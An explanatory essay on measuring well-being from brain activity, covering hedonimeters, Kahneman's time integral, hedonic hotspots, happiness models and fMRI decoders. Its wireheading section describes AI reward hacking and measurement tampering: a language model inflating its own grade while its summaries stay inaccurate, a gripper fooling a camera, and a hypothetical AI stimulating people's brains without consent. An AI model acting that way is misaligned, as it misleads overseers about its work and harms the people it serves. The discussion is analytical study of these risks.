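# Measuring Subjective Well-Being in the Brain, and the Problem of Wireheading

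## What would it mean to measure well-being in the brain?

Subjective well-being is how good a person's life feels to them and how good they judge it to be. Psychologists and national statistical offices measure it by asking people, usually on a numbered scale. Measuring it in the brain would mean estimating it from recordings of brain activity. This would be useful because memory distorts people's answers and some people, such as infants, cannot answer at all. But a person, a government or an AI system could also try to raise the resulting number, and the easiest way might be wireheading, which means raising the number without doing much to improve anyone's life.

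### Two feelings and a judgement

The usual definition of subjective well-being goes back to the psychologist Ed Diener, who in 1984 divided it into life satisfaction, frequent positive affect and infrequent negative affect. "Affect" means feeling and mood. People feel affect at particular moments, whether or not anybody asks about it, whereas life satisfaction is a judgement they reach by thinking about their lives as a whole. The pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience is called its valence.

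Surveys ask people separately how they judge their lives and how they have been feeling. *Toward a Resolution of the Tripartite Structure of Subjective Well-Being* (Busseri, 2015) analysed data from MIDUS, a long-running study of American adults. Respondents rated their lives "these days" from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best possible. They also reported how often in the past 30 days they had felt cheerful, nervous, or so sad that nothing could cheer them up. People who rate their lives highly tend to report better feelings too, but the two can differ. For example, someone nursing a dying parent may feel wretched on most days and still judge their life a good one.

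Researchers have not settled how the three parts combine. Busseri compared four approaches that researchers use, often without saying which: treating the parts as three separate things, treating them as signs of one underlying factor, treating them as a causal system in which feelings shape the judgement, and adding them into a composite score. A composite score needs weights, and Busseri found that nobody had systematically worked out what they should be. Anyone building a brain measure faces the same problem. Even if a device tracked pleasant feeling perfectly, we would still not know how much an hour of it counts against a low score on the ladder.

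The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that publishes guidelines for national surveys, divides subjective well-being a little differently, into life evaluation, affect and eudaimonia. Eudaimonia is a sense that one is living well, that what one does has meaning and that one is competent and autonomous. It seems to be partly a feeling and partly a judgement, so someone using Diener's scheme could divide it between the two. Life satisfaction has had the most success in practice. By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries collected data on it in nationally representative household surveys, while their questions about affect still varied.

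### How the parts relate to a good life

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean whatever is good in itself for a person. They disagree about what that is, and so about how much of it a measure of subjective well-being would capture.

Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience, so it consists entirely of Diener's two feelings, and life satisfaction matters only through the pleasure it brings. Desire theorists hold that well-being is getting what one wants, which neither a feeling nor a judgement can guarantee. A mother who wrongly believes that her son is safe feels fine, although what she wants has not happened. Life satisfaction theorists identify well-being with the judgement that one's life is going well, usually with conditions. *How Well Can We Measure Well-Being?* (Lu-Lerner, 2020) defends the version proposed by the philosophers Valerie Tiberius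 and Alexandra Plakias, who tie the judgement to the person's own values and set it aside where something undermines its authority. Objective list theorists count pleasure as one of several goods, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, that benefit a person whatever that person thinks of them.

In principle, a perfect pleasure meter would therefore measure all of well-being as a hedonist understands it. A desire theorist could use its readings only as evidence of well-being, and for an objective list theorist it would measure one item on a longer list. The best-known test of hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people any experience they like while they float in a tank.

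### From Bentham's calculus to objective happiness

People wanted to quantify pleasure long before brain scanning existed. In 1789, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain themselves. He proposed measuring them by their intensity, duration, certainty, and fecundity (their tendency to bring further pleasures).

Bentham had no instrument for measuring pleasure, but in *Mathematical psychics* (1881) the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined one, which he named the hedonimeter. This "psychophysical machine" would continually register the height of a person's pleasure and trace it as a curve on a moving surface. The quantity of happiness between two moments would be the area between the curve and the zero line. Edgeworth's standard of accuracy was the "verdict of consciousness", and he allowed that even his ideal machine might diverge from it by some law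 of errors. As Colander (2007) recounts in *Edgeworth's Hedonimeter and the Quest to Measure Utility*, Edgeworth believed that utility was directly measurable and looked to the new "physio-psychology" of his day for the means.

Over the following decades, economists instead came to use "utility" for the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, which an observer can infer from behaviour. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, called this decision utility and distinguished it from experienced utility, the pleasure or pain itself. Their example is a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a shock. He never remembers the shock, so each morning he is indifferent between the two, and his choices don't reveal the large difference in experienced utility.

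People with ordinary memories make a milder version of the same mistake. In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues review, participants held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most of them found less unpleasant but still unpleasant. Given a choice of which trial to repeat, 69% of the 32 participants picked the longer one. They chose based on how they remembered the trials, and the longer one ended less painfully, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one and some extra.

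If memory neglects duration, then a sound total has to come from moment-by-moment records, and the 1997 paper sets out conditions under which such a total makes sense. There are three. Adding a neutral stretch of time, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, changes nothing. Improving any moment never makes the whole worse. Swapping one stretch for a better one makes the whole better, whatever comes before or after. Kahneman and his co-authors proved that these conditions hold exactly when one can rank episodes by an integral over time:

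U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is how good or bad the person feels at time t, with zero as the neutral point. The function v converts ratings into amounts. It never decreases as the rating rises, and it maps zero to zero.

If we assume for now that the ratings already are amounts, so that v changes nothing, an afternoon with two hours at +3 and one hour at −2 has a total of 2 × 3 + 1 × (−2) = 4. The order of the hours matters only if it changes how they feel, and the ratings already include any such change. The average is 4 divided by 3 hours, or about 1.33. In *Objective happiness*, Kahneman (1999) gave that name to the average of momentary utility over a period. A fourth hour at +1 would raise the total to 5 but lower the average to 1.25, so whether to add it depends on which one we want to maximize.

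The total also depends on v. Suppose an hour labeled −2 is actually much worse, and its proper amount is −7. The three-hour afternoon then totals 6 − 7 = −1, so it would have been better to sleep through it. A machine could therefore rank a person's moments correctly from worst to best, and find the neutral point, but still get the sign of the afternoon's total wrong.

Only the calculation of objective happiness is objective, since the data are people's own reports. These are usually collected by experience sampling, in which a handheld device prompts participants at random moments to say what they are doing and how they feel. In the *Preface* to their 1999 handbook on well-being, Kahneman, Diener and Schwarz predicted that real-time reports and physiological readings would eventually set the standard for measuring the pleasures and pains of a life. In *Living, and thinking about it*, Kahneman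 and Riis later named a difference in activity between the left and right sides of the front of the brain as the most promising physiological measure, and thought that a portable device to read it was technically feasible.

By then Kahneman and Riis had withdrawn Kahneman's 1999 view that life satisfaction was a flawed indicator of objective happiness. They argued that evaluations drive decisions and that people care deeply about the story of their lives, and they recommended measuring experience and evaluation separately. In a 2018 interview Kahneman said that satisfaction with one's remembered life was the more important of the two. This is awkward for anyone who wants to build the hedonimeter now, because Kahneman, who did more than any other modern theorist to justify its arithmetic, came to doubt that the result was what people want.

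### Markers, decoders and proxies

A modern hedonimeter would start from a neural marker, a measurable feature of brain activity or structure that researchers use to estimate a mental state. The left–right difference that interested Kahneman and Riis is one. Researchers have three main ways of recording such features:

- Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records changes in blood oxygen across the whole brain, which follow the activity of nerve cells with a lag of several seconds.
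- Scalp electroencephalography (EEG) records, within milliseconds, the faint voltages that large groups of nerve cells produce together, mostly near the brain's surface.
- Implanted electrodes record the electrical activity of cells close to their tips, even deep in the brain, but they require surgery.

All of these methods detect changes in either blood or voltage. To estimate what a person feels from these recordings, researchers use a statistical model called a decoder. They typically record people's brain activity while those people report their feelings, fit the decoder to some of the paired recordings and reports, and test it on the rest. Because the decoder is trained on what people report as pleasure, Edgeworth's verdict of consciousness is still the standard.

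The decoder's output is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about, as exam marks stand in for learning. A proxy can work very well as long as people only read it, but it tends to stop tracking what it stands for once someone tries to raise it (Goodhart's law). The decoder's output faces this problem when it becomes a brain-based target, a number computed from brain measurements that a person, an institution or a machine tries to raise.

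### The two senses of wireheading

The word "wireheading" comes from science fiction. In Larry Niven's Known Space stories, beginning with a 1969 novella, a wirehead is someone with an implant that sends current to the pleasure centre of the brain. Most wireheads die because they stop meeting their basic needs. The idea is older than the word. Niven's stories refer to rats that pressed a lever for electrical stimulation, as James Olds and Peter Milner's rats did in the 1950s. Niven also invented the tasp, a device that stimulates another person's pleasure centre from a distance, without surgery or the need for consent.

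In its first sense, wireheading is the direct stimulation of a person's brain for pleasure. Alignment Forum's *Wireheading*, a reference entry on a website for AI safety research, also describes a looser usage that covers any method of maximising a good feeling that fails to bring about what people value. Cocaine and gambling count as wireheading in this looser sense.

The second sense of wireheading concerns AI. Developers train many AI systems by reward, a number that is meant to go up when the system does its task well. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, define wireheading as manipulating the apparatus that measures reward instead of pursuing what the reward is meant to encourage. In their formal account, the designer cares about the true state of the world, but the system's reward depends only on an observation of that state. A wireheading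 action changes the observation directly, instead of by changing the state as an honest action would. The simplest case is a system that grades its own work. Africa and Ting trained a small language model to summarise news articles and used the model's own grade as its reward. The reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while the accuracy of the summaries stayed near 0.05.

Reward hacking is a wider category that includes every case in which a system exploits a gap between the reward and the designer's aim, in many cases without tampering with the measurement. For example, a program that piles up points by exploiting a bug in a video game has an accurate score, but the designer wrongly assumed that points meant good play. Africa and Ting treat wireheading as the subset in which the system tampers with the observation, though the border is not always sharp. They list as reward hacking a robotic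 gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object. By their own formal definition, this looks rather like wireheading, because the gripper changed the picture without moving the object. The distinction matters because they propose a better description of the goal as the remedy for ordinary reward hacking, but for wireheading they propose a design in which the system cannot control its own reward signal.

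When an AI's target is a measurement of the brain, both senses of wireheading can occur at once. Suppose an AI system has the job of raising the output of a pleasure decoder for some group of people. It could try to improve their work, health and friendships, which is slow and uncertain. Or it could stimulate their brains, which would raise the decoder's output by turning them into wireheads in Niven's sense. The Alignment Forum entry warns that any powerful AI with the simple goal of increasing human happiness might do this, and might do it without people's consent, as the owner of a tasp does.

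The case does not fall clearly on either side of Africa and Ting's distinction. If the AI fed false data to the decoder, that would be tampering. But if it stimulated the brain and the person really felt pleasure, the decoder would be reading correctly, and any fault would lie in choosing pleasure as the goal. A secure scanner would not prevent this. For brain-based targets, it therefore makes sense to define wireheading broadly, as raising a measured value by acting on the instrument or directly on the brain state it reads, rather than through the things in life the instrument was meant to register.

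The current may not even feel good. The Alignment Forum entry mentions evidence that reward and pleasure are distinct in the brain, so stimulation may leave a person eager for more without making them happy.

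## Which brain processes make an experience pleasant?

People can want something they do not enjoy, because the brain produces wanting and enjoyment through partly separate processes. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) divides reward into liking (the pleasure reaction to a thing), wanting (the motivation to pursue it) and learning (connecting it with the cues and actions that lead to it). These components usually occur together, with wanting strongest while an animal searches for food and liking strongest while it eats. To measure liking separately, researchers cannot rely on how hard the animal works for food or how much it eats, because both also depend on wanting.

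### Reading liking from a face

The usual measure of pleasure in animals is the taste-reactivity test. On their first day of life, human infants relax their faces and lick their lips at a sweet taste, and make a disgusted face at a bitter one. Apes and monkeys make matching expressions. Rats stick out their tongues rhythmically and lick the sides of their mouths at a sweet taste, and gape and shake their heads at a bitter one. An experimenter runs the solution into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube, so that the rat does not have to seek or choose it, and then counts the reactions on video.

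The basic circuit for these movements lies in the brainstem, but the forebrain controls it. Hunger, fullness, and learned preferences and aversions all change how a rat reacts to the same sugar solution. The count therefore reflects how good the taste is to the animal at that moment, as well as what is in the solution.

Berridge and Kringelbach call the reaction "liking", in quotation marks, to distinguish it from the conscious feeling of pleasure, which may need further brain mechanisms.

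### Hotspots for liking

To find what causes liking, researchers inject a tiny amount of a drug at one spot in a rat's brain and test whether sugar then produces more of the positive reactions. At most sites it does not. Berridge and Kringelbach call the sites where it does "hedonic hotspots". Each is about a cubic millimetre in a rat and perhaps a cubic centimetre in a person, if hotspots scale with brain size.

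One hotspot takes up about a tenth of the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the front of the brain. When researchers inject this hotspot with a drug that activates mu opioid receptors, the main target of morphine, liking reactions to sugar at least double. Anandamide, an endocannabinoid (one of the brain's own cannabis-like chemicals), has a similar effect in an overlapping area. Towards the back of the same structure is a "coldspot", where opioid drugs cut liking reactions by about half. Injected there, the mu opioid drug still makes rats want food as strongly as it does in the hotspot, so a single injection can increase a rat's desire for food that it now likes less.

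A second hotspot lies at the rear of the ventral pallidum, which receives much of the output of the nucleus accumbens. Opioids and orexin, a signalling molecule involved in appetite, each more than double liking there. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* reports that the same kind of opioid stimulation in the front half of the pallidum reduced both liking and food intake, so liking and wanting do change together in some places.

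The pallidal hotspot is also the only known site where damage abolishes liking for sweetness. Rats with that damage gape and shake their heads at sugar as though it were bitter. Damage to the accumbens hotspot has no such effect, so this hotspot can intensify liking but isn't necessary for it. If researchers block opioid signals in either hotspot, stimulating the other no longer increases liking.

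Researchers have found further hotspots in the parabrachial nucleus of the brainstem and in two areas of cortex, the orbitofrontal cortex (above the eyes) and the insula (folded in behind the temples). The newest is in the olfactory tubercle, a region that receives signals about smell. Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, injected 13 rats in its inner front part and 12 in its outer front part. Each rat received three drugs and a drug-free control on separate days, and tasted a weak sugar solution after each injection. In the inner part, an opioid raised liking reactions to 173% of the control level, orexin raised them to 183%, and muscimol, which mimics the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, raised them to 198%. In the outer part, none of the drugs increased liking, and the opioid reduced it to 61%. The evidence for that reduction is weaker because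 an overall test for differences among the treatments at that site was not significant.

After the injection but before they tasted sugar, the rats made no liking reactions. The drug only amplified their response to a pleasant taste. If human hotspots work the same way, stimulating one might make a good meal more enjoyable but do little for a person with nothing to enjoy.

Murata and Berridge also looked for signs that the hotspots act as one network. After opioid injections, they counted cells containing Fos, a protein that recently active nerve cells produce. Counts rose in the pallidal and orbitofrontal hotspots, but neither increase remained significant after correction for the 22 regions examined, and the accumbens hotspot showed no significant change. The interdependence of the accumbens and the pallidum is well supported, but a single pleasure circuit spanning all the hotspots is still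 a hypothesis.

### What dopamine does

Dopamine, a chemical messenger that midbrain cells release into the nucleus accumbens and elsewhere, was long the standard candidate for the brain's pleasure signal. But in taste-reactivity tests, blocking dopamine with drugs does not diminish rats' liking reactions to sugar, although the rats seek food less and sometimes eat less of it. Even destroying the dopamine projections to the forebrain's reward structures leaves these reactions intact. Raising dopamine in the accumbens hotspot increases rats' desire to eat by as much as opioids do, but does not change how much they like the sugar.

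| What researchers changed in rats | Liking reactions to sugar | Wanting food |
|---|---|---|
| Mu opioid signals raised in the accumbens hotspot | At least doubled | Up |
| Mu opioid signals raised in the accumbens coldspot | About halved | Up |
| Dopamine raised in the accumbens hotspot | Unchanged | Up |
| Dopamine blocked | Unchanged | Down |

In these experiments, wanting varies with dopamine but liking does not. Opioids can increase both, but their effect on liking depends on exactly where they act, so opioid activity is a poor guide to pleasure unless we also know where in the brain it occurs.

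The location of a chemical event in the brain may not be enough to determine its emotional effect either. Berridge and Kringelbach describe experiments with a drug that blocks one type of signal in the nucleus accumbens. Near the front it made rats eat more than twice as much as usual, and near the back it frightened them so that they tried to escape or to bury imaginary threats. The boundary between the two zones moved with the surroundings, so the same chemical event at the same site can go with either desire or dread, depending on the room. In a dark, quiet home room the appetite zone expanded, and under bright lights and loud rock music the fear zone spread over much of it.

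### The human evidence

Researchers cannot ethically inject drugs into people's brains to map their pleasures, so most human evidence comes from imaging, which records brain activity without changing it. Food, sex, drugs, music and the sight of loved ones activate overlapping regions, and Berridge and Kringelbach take this as a sign that the brain handles different pleasures in a common currency. But scanners might miss small or fast differences in brain activity between these pleasures.

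Activity in the middle of the front part of the orbitofrontal cortex seems to track pleasure best. The strongest evidence comes from experiments that change how pleasant a stimulus is without changing the stimulus itself. After people eat a lot of one food, its taste becomes less pleasant and activity in this region declines. Results are less consistent for the difference in activity between the left and right sides of the front of the brain, which Kahneman and Riis had hoped could serve as a measure of well-being. Some studies link greater activity on the left to higher well-being, while others link pleasure to activity on both sides about equally.

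Brain activity that tracks pleasure doesn't necessarily cause it. In the 1950s, surgeons removed or disconnected most of the prefrontal lobe in thousands of lobotomy patients. As far as anyone could tell, these patients kept most of their pleasures. One later patient had lost the orbitofrontal cortex, the front of the insula and the amygdala, among other areas, and still reported "a strong feeling of happiness" at playing games with the researchers. So the orbitofrontal cortex may be a good place to measure pleasure, but changing its activity might not change what a person feels.

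The role of opioids in pleasure is harder to establish in people than in rats. *Neuropsychological Functions of μ- and δ-Opioid Systems* describes dense opioid receptors in the nucleus accumbens and mu receptors throughout the ventral pallidum, which is consistent with the rat findings. Positron emission tomography (PET) can provide more evidence. A radioactive tracer attaches to the receptors, and if less of it attaches during a pleasant experience, the brain has probably released its own opioids. That would still be only a correlation. Researchers can test for cause with a drug that blocks the receptors, since pleasure should fall if opioids produce it. But a pill reaches the whole brain, and the rat experiments suggest that blocking opioids in a hotspot should reduce liking, while blocking them in a coldspot might increase it. Any result therefore calls for caution, and a weak overall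 effect could hide two strong, opposing ones.

Human drug studies of dopamine give more mixed results than the table shows. L-dopa, a drug that raises dopamine levels, did not improve the mood of healthy volunteers in an experiment that Robb Rutledge and colleagues cite in their work on momentary happiness. But in a study of 30 people, which Rutledge (2016) summarised in lecture slides, L-dopa made participants happier after small rewards, about as happy as they were after larger ones. Dopamine may therefore affect how people feel about rewards without being a general source of pleasure. The rat studies do not contradict this, because they measured responses to a taste rather than self-rated happiness.

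### Does the rat feel anything?

Critics can accept every result about taste reactivity and still deny that it concerns pleasure. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux recommended that his field study emotional reactions and leave subjective emotions aside. Some of the evidence that Berridge and Kringelbach review supports this caution. Rats still react positively to sweet tastes after researchers cut through the midbrain and disconnect the whole forebrain. Unless the brainstem can produce pleasure by itself, those reactions can occur without pleasure. In people too, very brief or mild stimuli can produce an emotional reaction that changes what someone does next, although the person reports no feeling.

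But an intact rat's reactions depend on the forebrain and vary with its hunger and past experience, much as a person's enjoyment of food does. Berridge and Kringelbach argue that the reaction and the feeling usually go together, and that the reaction is sometimes a better guide than people's own ratings, which shift with framing and with their theories about how they ought to feel. They also describe children born with almost no cortex who smile, giggle and respond to music. Believing that these children feel joy makes it easier to believe that rats do, but the example does not settle much, because someone who doubts it of rats will probably doubt it of the children too.

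The distinction between liking and wanting holds whichever side of this dispute is right, because it requires only that two kinds of behaviour have different causes. The claim that hotspots generate felt pleasure is less secure, because it rests on the resemblance between rats' facial expressions and ours, and on human studies that mostly show correlation.

### Better than expected

The taste test measures the reaction to one stimulus at a time, but a person's feelings over an afternoon depend on a succession of events. *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues, 2014) investigates how these add up. In a brain scanner, 26 people made 150 choices between a sure amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, they moved a cursor to rate their current happiness, on a scale that the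 researchers converted to 0–100. On average, participants turned their initial £20 into £28.51 but ended no happier. Their mean rating went from 60 to 54, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Their ratings moved up and down a good deal along the way, and the following equation described the movements best:

Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

Each sum runs over all the choices j from the first to the latest, t. CR is the certain reward, if the person chose it. EV is the expected value of the gamble, if they chose that. For example, a coin flip between £2 and nothing has an EV of £1. RPE is the reward prediction error, the difference between what the gamble paid and its expected value. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ measure how strongly each quantity affects happiness, and w₀ is the person's baseline. The forgetting factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes older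 events count for less. It averaged 0.61, so £1 won five choices ago had 0.61⁵, or about 8%, of the effect of £1 won just now.

On average, the equation accounted for 47% of the variation in a person's ratings. Rutledge and colleagues repeated the experiment with groups of 22 and 21 people, many of them from the first group, and then with 18,420 people who played a shorter version on their phones for points. All three weights were again positive, and expected value again had a smaller weight than prediction error. According to FORRT's atlas of replications, a preregistered replication by Vanhasbroeck and colleagues (2021), *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, mostly confirmed the results. More recently, *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* added a term for gradual drift to the equation and accounted for 47% to 69% of the variation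 in four sets of data.

Because w₃ is larger than w₂, low expectations raise the score once the outcome is known. If a gamble pays R, its immediate effect on happiness is

w₂ EV + w₃ (R − EV) = w₃ R − (w₃ − w₂) EV

so for the same payment, a lower expected value means a higher rating. Suppose for illustration that w₂ is 3 points per pound and w₃ is 6. Someone whose gamble pays nothing, when it could have paid £2, had an expected value of £1 and loses 3 points: 3 × 1 + 6 × (−1). If the alternative was losing £2, the expected value was −£1 and the person gains 3 points: 3 × (−1) + 6 × 1. Both people received nothing, and their ratings are 6 points apart.

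In an example adapted from Rutledge and colleagues, a flight is an hour late, and each hour of delay counts as a loss of £1. Passengers who expected to leave on time have a prediction error of −1, which lowers their happiness by 6 points. Suppose instead that the airline first announces a 50% chance of a six-hour delay. The expected value is then −3, and when the delay turns out to be one hour, the prediction error is +2. The effect on happiness is 3 × (−3) + 6 × 2 = +3. The announcement therefore leaves passengers 9 points happier at the end of the wait, even though the plane leaves no earlier.

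While the frightened passengers wait to learn the outcome, only their expectation affects how they feel, and it makes them feel 9 points worse. If the waiting and the relief last equally long, they total −9 + 3 = −6, and the others, who felt nothing unusual until the delay, total 0 − 6 = −6. The announcement would then have gained nothing on Kahneman's integral over time, though it would look like a success to anyone who surveyed passengers only at the gate.

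In these gambles people knew the odds and had nothing to learn. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, gave 75 people a game that required learning. On each round participants picked one of two racing cars. The screen showed how many points each car would earn them if it won, but they had to learn from experience which car won more often. The points varied at random. In one version the better car won 80% of its races throughout, and in the other the cars swapped roles every 20 rounds.

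People considered both which car was likely to win and the size of the prize when they chose. Their happiness mainly followed the probability prediction error, which is the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus their estimated chance of winning. A win gives an error of +0.2 if they had estimated an 80% chance and +0.8 if they had estimated 20%, whatever the size of the prize. In the stable version, this error explained 50% of the variation in happiness, compared with 38% for an error that included the size of the prize. In the changing version, the figures were 44% and 39%.

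The paper's title somewhat overstates what its data show. A simpler model that counted only recent wins and losses, with no learned expectations, did about as well overall and slightly better in the changing version. The experiment gives good evidence that prize size mattered little to happiness, but weaker evidence that learning was the reason. Blain and Rutledge expect prize size to matter in tasks where people have to learn about it.

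### Momentum and habituation

If prediction errors drive momentary happiness, good conditions should stop producing it once people expect them. In *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (2016), Eldar and colleagues propose that this fading is part of how mood does its job. They suggest that mood tracks whether rewards are getting better or worse, and that people use this to adjust what they learn. For instance, a shopkeeper whose first three customers spend more than usual can reasonably expect more from the fourth, without learning about each customer separately. The same mechanism can misfire when people mistake a run of good or bad luck for a trend, making them too optimistic or pessimistic.

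*Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* describes models in which each prediction error raises or lowers mood, so that mood follows the rate at which rewards change. Mood stays high while rewards keep improving, because expectations lag behind. When rewards stop changing, whether they are high or low, expectations catch up and mood returns to neutral.

How mood affects learning and decisions is still uncertain. In Eldar's model, mood affects only learning. *Mood fluctuations shift cost–benefit tradeoffs in economic decisions* reports an experiment that changed people's moods with feedback unrelated to the outcomes of their choices. A better mood made them more willing to accept costs for a larger reward, which Eldar's model does not predict. In both accounts, mood responds to changes in how much reward is available.

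Over longer periods the result is habituation. *The pursuit of happiness* (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022) identifies two reasons why lasting happiness is hard to achieve. People's expectations adapt to their circumstances, and people compare what they have with what they aspire to. Suppose someone gets a pay rise of £400 a month, and each month their expectations close half of the remaining gap between expected and actual pay. The prediction error is £400 in the first month, £200 in the second and £100 in the third, and by the tenth month it is less than £1. If their aspirations have risen beyond the new salary, they may feel worse off than before.

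### Liking as a first guess

A similar idea may apply to liking itself. An animal that learns from rewards needs to know which of its actions led to nutritious food. It cannot easily tell, because the gut takes a long time to assess nutritional value, and by then the animal has done many other things. Dayan (2022), in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, proposes that liking is an immediate guess, based on taste, at the food's eventual worth, and that the brain cancels this guess when the gut's assessment arrives.

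He expresses this with a method from machine learning called potential-based shaping. The error from which the animal learns at time t is

δₜ = rₜ + [φₜ₊₁ − φₜ] + Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

Here r is the actual reward from digestion, V is the animal's learned forecast of future reward, and φ is the guess based on taste. Liking corresponds to the term in square brackets, the change in the guess. When a rat tastes something very sweet, φ might jump from 0 to 2, giving the rat immediate feedback that it has done something right. When digestion ends, φ goes back to 0 and the bracket is −2, which is why Dayan compares liking to a loan. These changes sum to zero over the whole episode, so they speed up learning without distorting what the animal eventually learns.

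In Dayan's simulation, a very sweet flavour with no nutrients became attractive quickly and then lost all its value. A flavour whose sweetness matched its nutrients reached its proper value almost immediately. A nutritious flavour with no sweetness gained value slowly but ended up the most attractive of the three. To his knowledge, nobody had run this experiment on animals, but researchers have separated taste from nutrition by letting animals lick one substance while a tube delivers another to the stomach. In the long run, how much the animals consume depends mostly on what reaches the gut. This fits the proposal, but the theory is much more speculative for liking music or company, because neither has an obvious counterpart to digestion.

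### What a marker would register

These findings limit what a neural marker of reward can show about pleasure. A sensor that measured dopamine, or a device that recorded how hard people work to get something, would give high readings for a person with a strong craving, whether or not they enjoyed what they craved. For the same reason, a patient who keeps pressing a button to send current to an implanted electrode may not find it pleasant, and Berridge and Kringelbach doubt that the famous pleasure electrodes produced much pleasure.

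In brain scans by Rutledge and colleagues, activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, rose and fell with the same expectations and prediction errors as happiness did, and activity there during the gambles predicted the next happiness rating. But when participants considered how happy they were, their answers were related to activity in the right insula and not in the ventral striatum. The striatum seemed to register the events that changed people's feelings, and the insula the feelings themselves.

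Even a perfect marker of momentary pleasure might say little about how good someone's circumstances are. If feeling were exactly proportional to the rate at which a person's circumstances x improve, Kahneman's total of momentary feeling would be

∫ (dx/dt) dt = x(end) − x(start)

and everything in between would drop out. Someone who lived for forty years in steady comfort would score zero, and someone who went from misery to modest comfort last week would score higher. A hedonist could accept this result, since pleasure that has faded is no longer there to count. It is a problem for anyone who thinks that the forty years of comfort were worth something in themselves.

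Real feelings are less extreme than that. The happiness equation includes the baseline w₀, which differs between people and does not fade, so part of a person's level of happiness persists. Blain and Rutledge found a lower baseline in people with more symptoms of depression, though only in the game where the cars swapped roles. But the equation does not explain the baseline, and the scans did not explain it either. Rutledge and colleagues had also asked participants how happy they were with their lives, and the insula's response showed no relation to the answers.

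## How well can happiness be read from brain activity today?

Researchers can use brain scans to track changes in one person's unpleasant feelings during a laboratory task fairly well. They have been much less successful at telling pleasant experiences from unpleasant ones, or at telling which of two people is happier. Published accuracy ranges from nearly perfect to barely better than guessing, largely because researchers have tried to predict very different things.

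### How researchers build a decoder

*A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature for Picture-Induced Negative Affect* (Chang, Gianaros and colleagues, 2015) describes a decoder that researchers still use for comparison. Participants in an fMRI scanner viewed neutral and distressing photographs and rated how negative they felt after each one, from 1 to 5. The scanner divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and records a signal from each. For each participant, the researchers combined the brain responses to all photographs with the same rating, producing up to five maps of brain activity, one for each rating.

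They then gave every voxel a weight, choosing the weights so that the weighted sum came close to the rating:

predicted rating = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the activity levels in the n voxels, and a positive weight means more activity predicts a worse feeling. Suppose only two voxels mattered, with weights of 2 and −1, and w₀ was 1. A map with activity of 1.5 in the first voxel and 0.5 in the second would give a predicted rating of 1 + (2 × 1.5) − (1 × 0.5) = 3.5.

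Each brain map contained far more voxels than there were maps in the study, so a model could match the ratings perfectly by picking up coincidences. Chang and colleagues guarded against this by grouping voxels that vary together into a smaller number of components, and by testing the decoder on people whose data they hadn't used to fit it. For cross-validation, they fitted the weights on 120 of 121 participants, predicted the ratings of the one left out, and repeated this for each participant. They kept back another 61 people for a final test.

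### What the accuracy figures mean

Most studies of this kind report a correlation, r, between predicted and actual ratings. It is 1 when the two rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 when they have no such relation. If both roughly follow a bell curve, the chance that a decoder puts two randomly chosen moments in the right order is

½ + arcsin(r)/π

This comes to 53% for r = 0.1, 60% for r = 0.3 and 86% for r = 0.9. Guessing would get 50%.

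In the final test, the correlation averaged 0.92 within each person, compared with 0.85 in cross-validation. No single region correlated nearly as strongly with the ratings. The correlation was 0.31 for average activity in the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that responds strongly to threats, and 0.32 for the insula.

The 0.92 overstates how well the decoder would work in use, because it comes from maps that each combine several photographs. For single photographs, r was 0.66 in cross-validation. Combining photographs cancels out much of the noise. If the noise is independent from one photograph to the next, averaging six of them would raise r from 0.66 to about 0.91. A hedonimeter of the kind Edgeworth imagined would have to work from moment to moment, so 0.66 is the more relevant figure.

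Correlation also ignores errors in the overall level. A decoder that always reads two points too high has the same r as a correct one. Chang and colleagues therefore also reported the typical size of the error, which was about 1.0 points in the final test and 1.2 in cross-validation. These are large errors on a scale from 1 to 5. Errors in level matter to anyone who wants to add up feelings over an afternoon, as Kahneman proposed, because the total depends on the actual amounts.

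Another common test is a forced choice, in which the decoder is given two maps from the same person and has to pick the one that reflects the worse feeling. It was right every time when one map came from photographs the person had rated 5 and the other from photographs they had rated 1, and 91% of the time when the ratings were 5 and 3. Forced choices are easier than they sound, because the decoder only has to compare two maps from one brain, not estimate how bad either feeling was.

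Distressing photographs also grab attention, so the decoder might have been detecting arousal of any kind. To check, the researchers applied it to scans of people in physical pain. It distinguished pain from the response to the photographs more than 90% of the time, and did not reliably distinguish strong pain from weak pain. These results are good evidence that the decoder detects something more specific than arousal. They also suggest that a general measure of unpleasantness would need more than this one pattern, since pain is unpleasant too.

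### Chocolate and chilli

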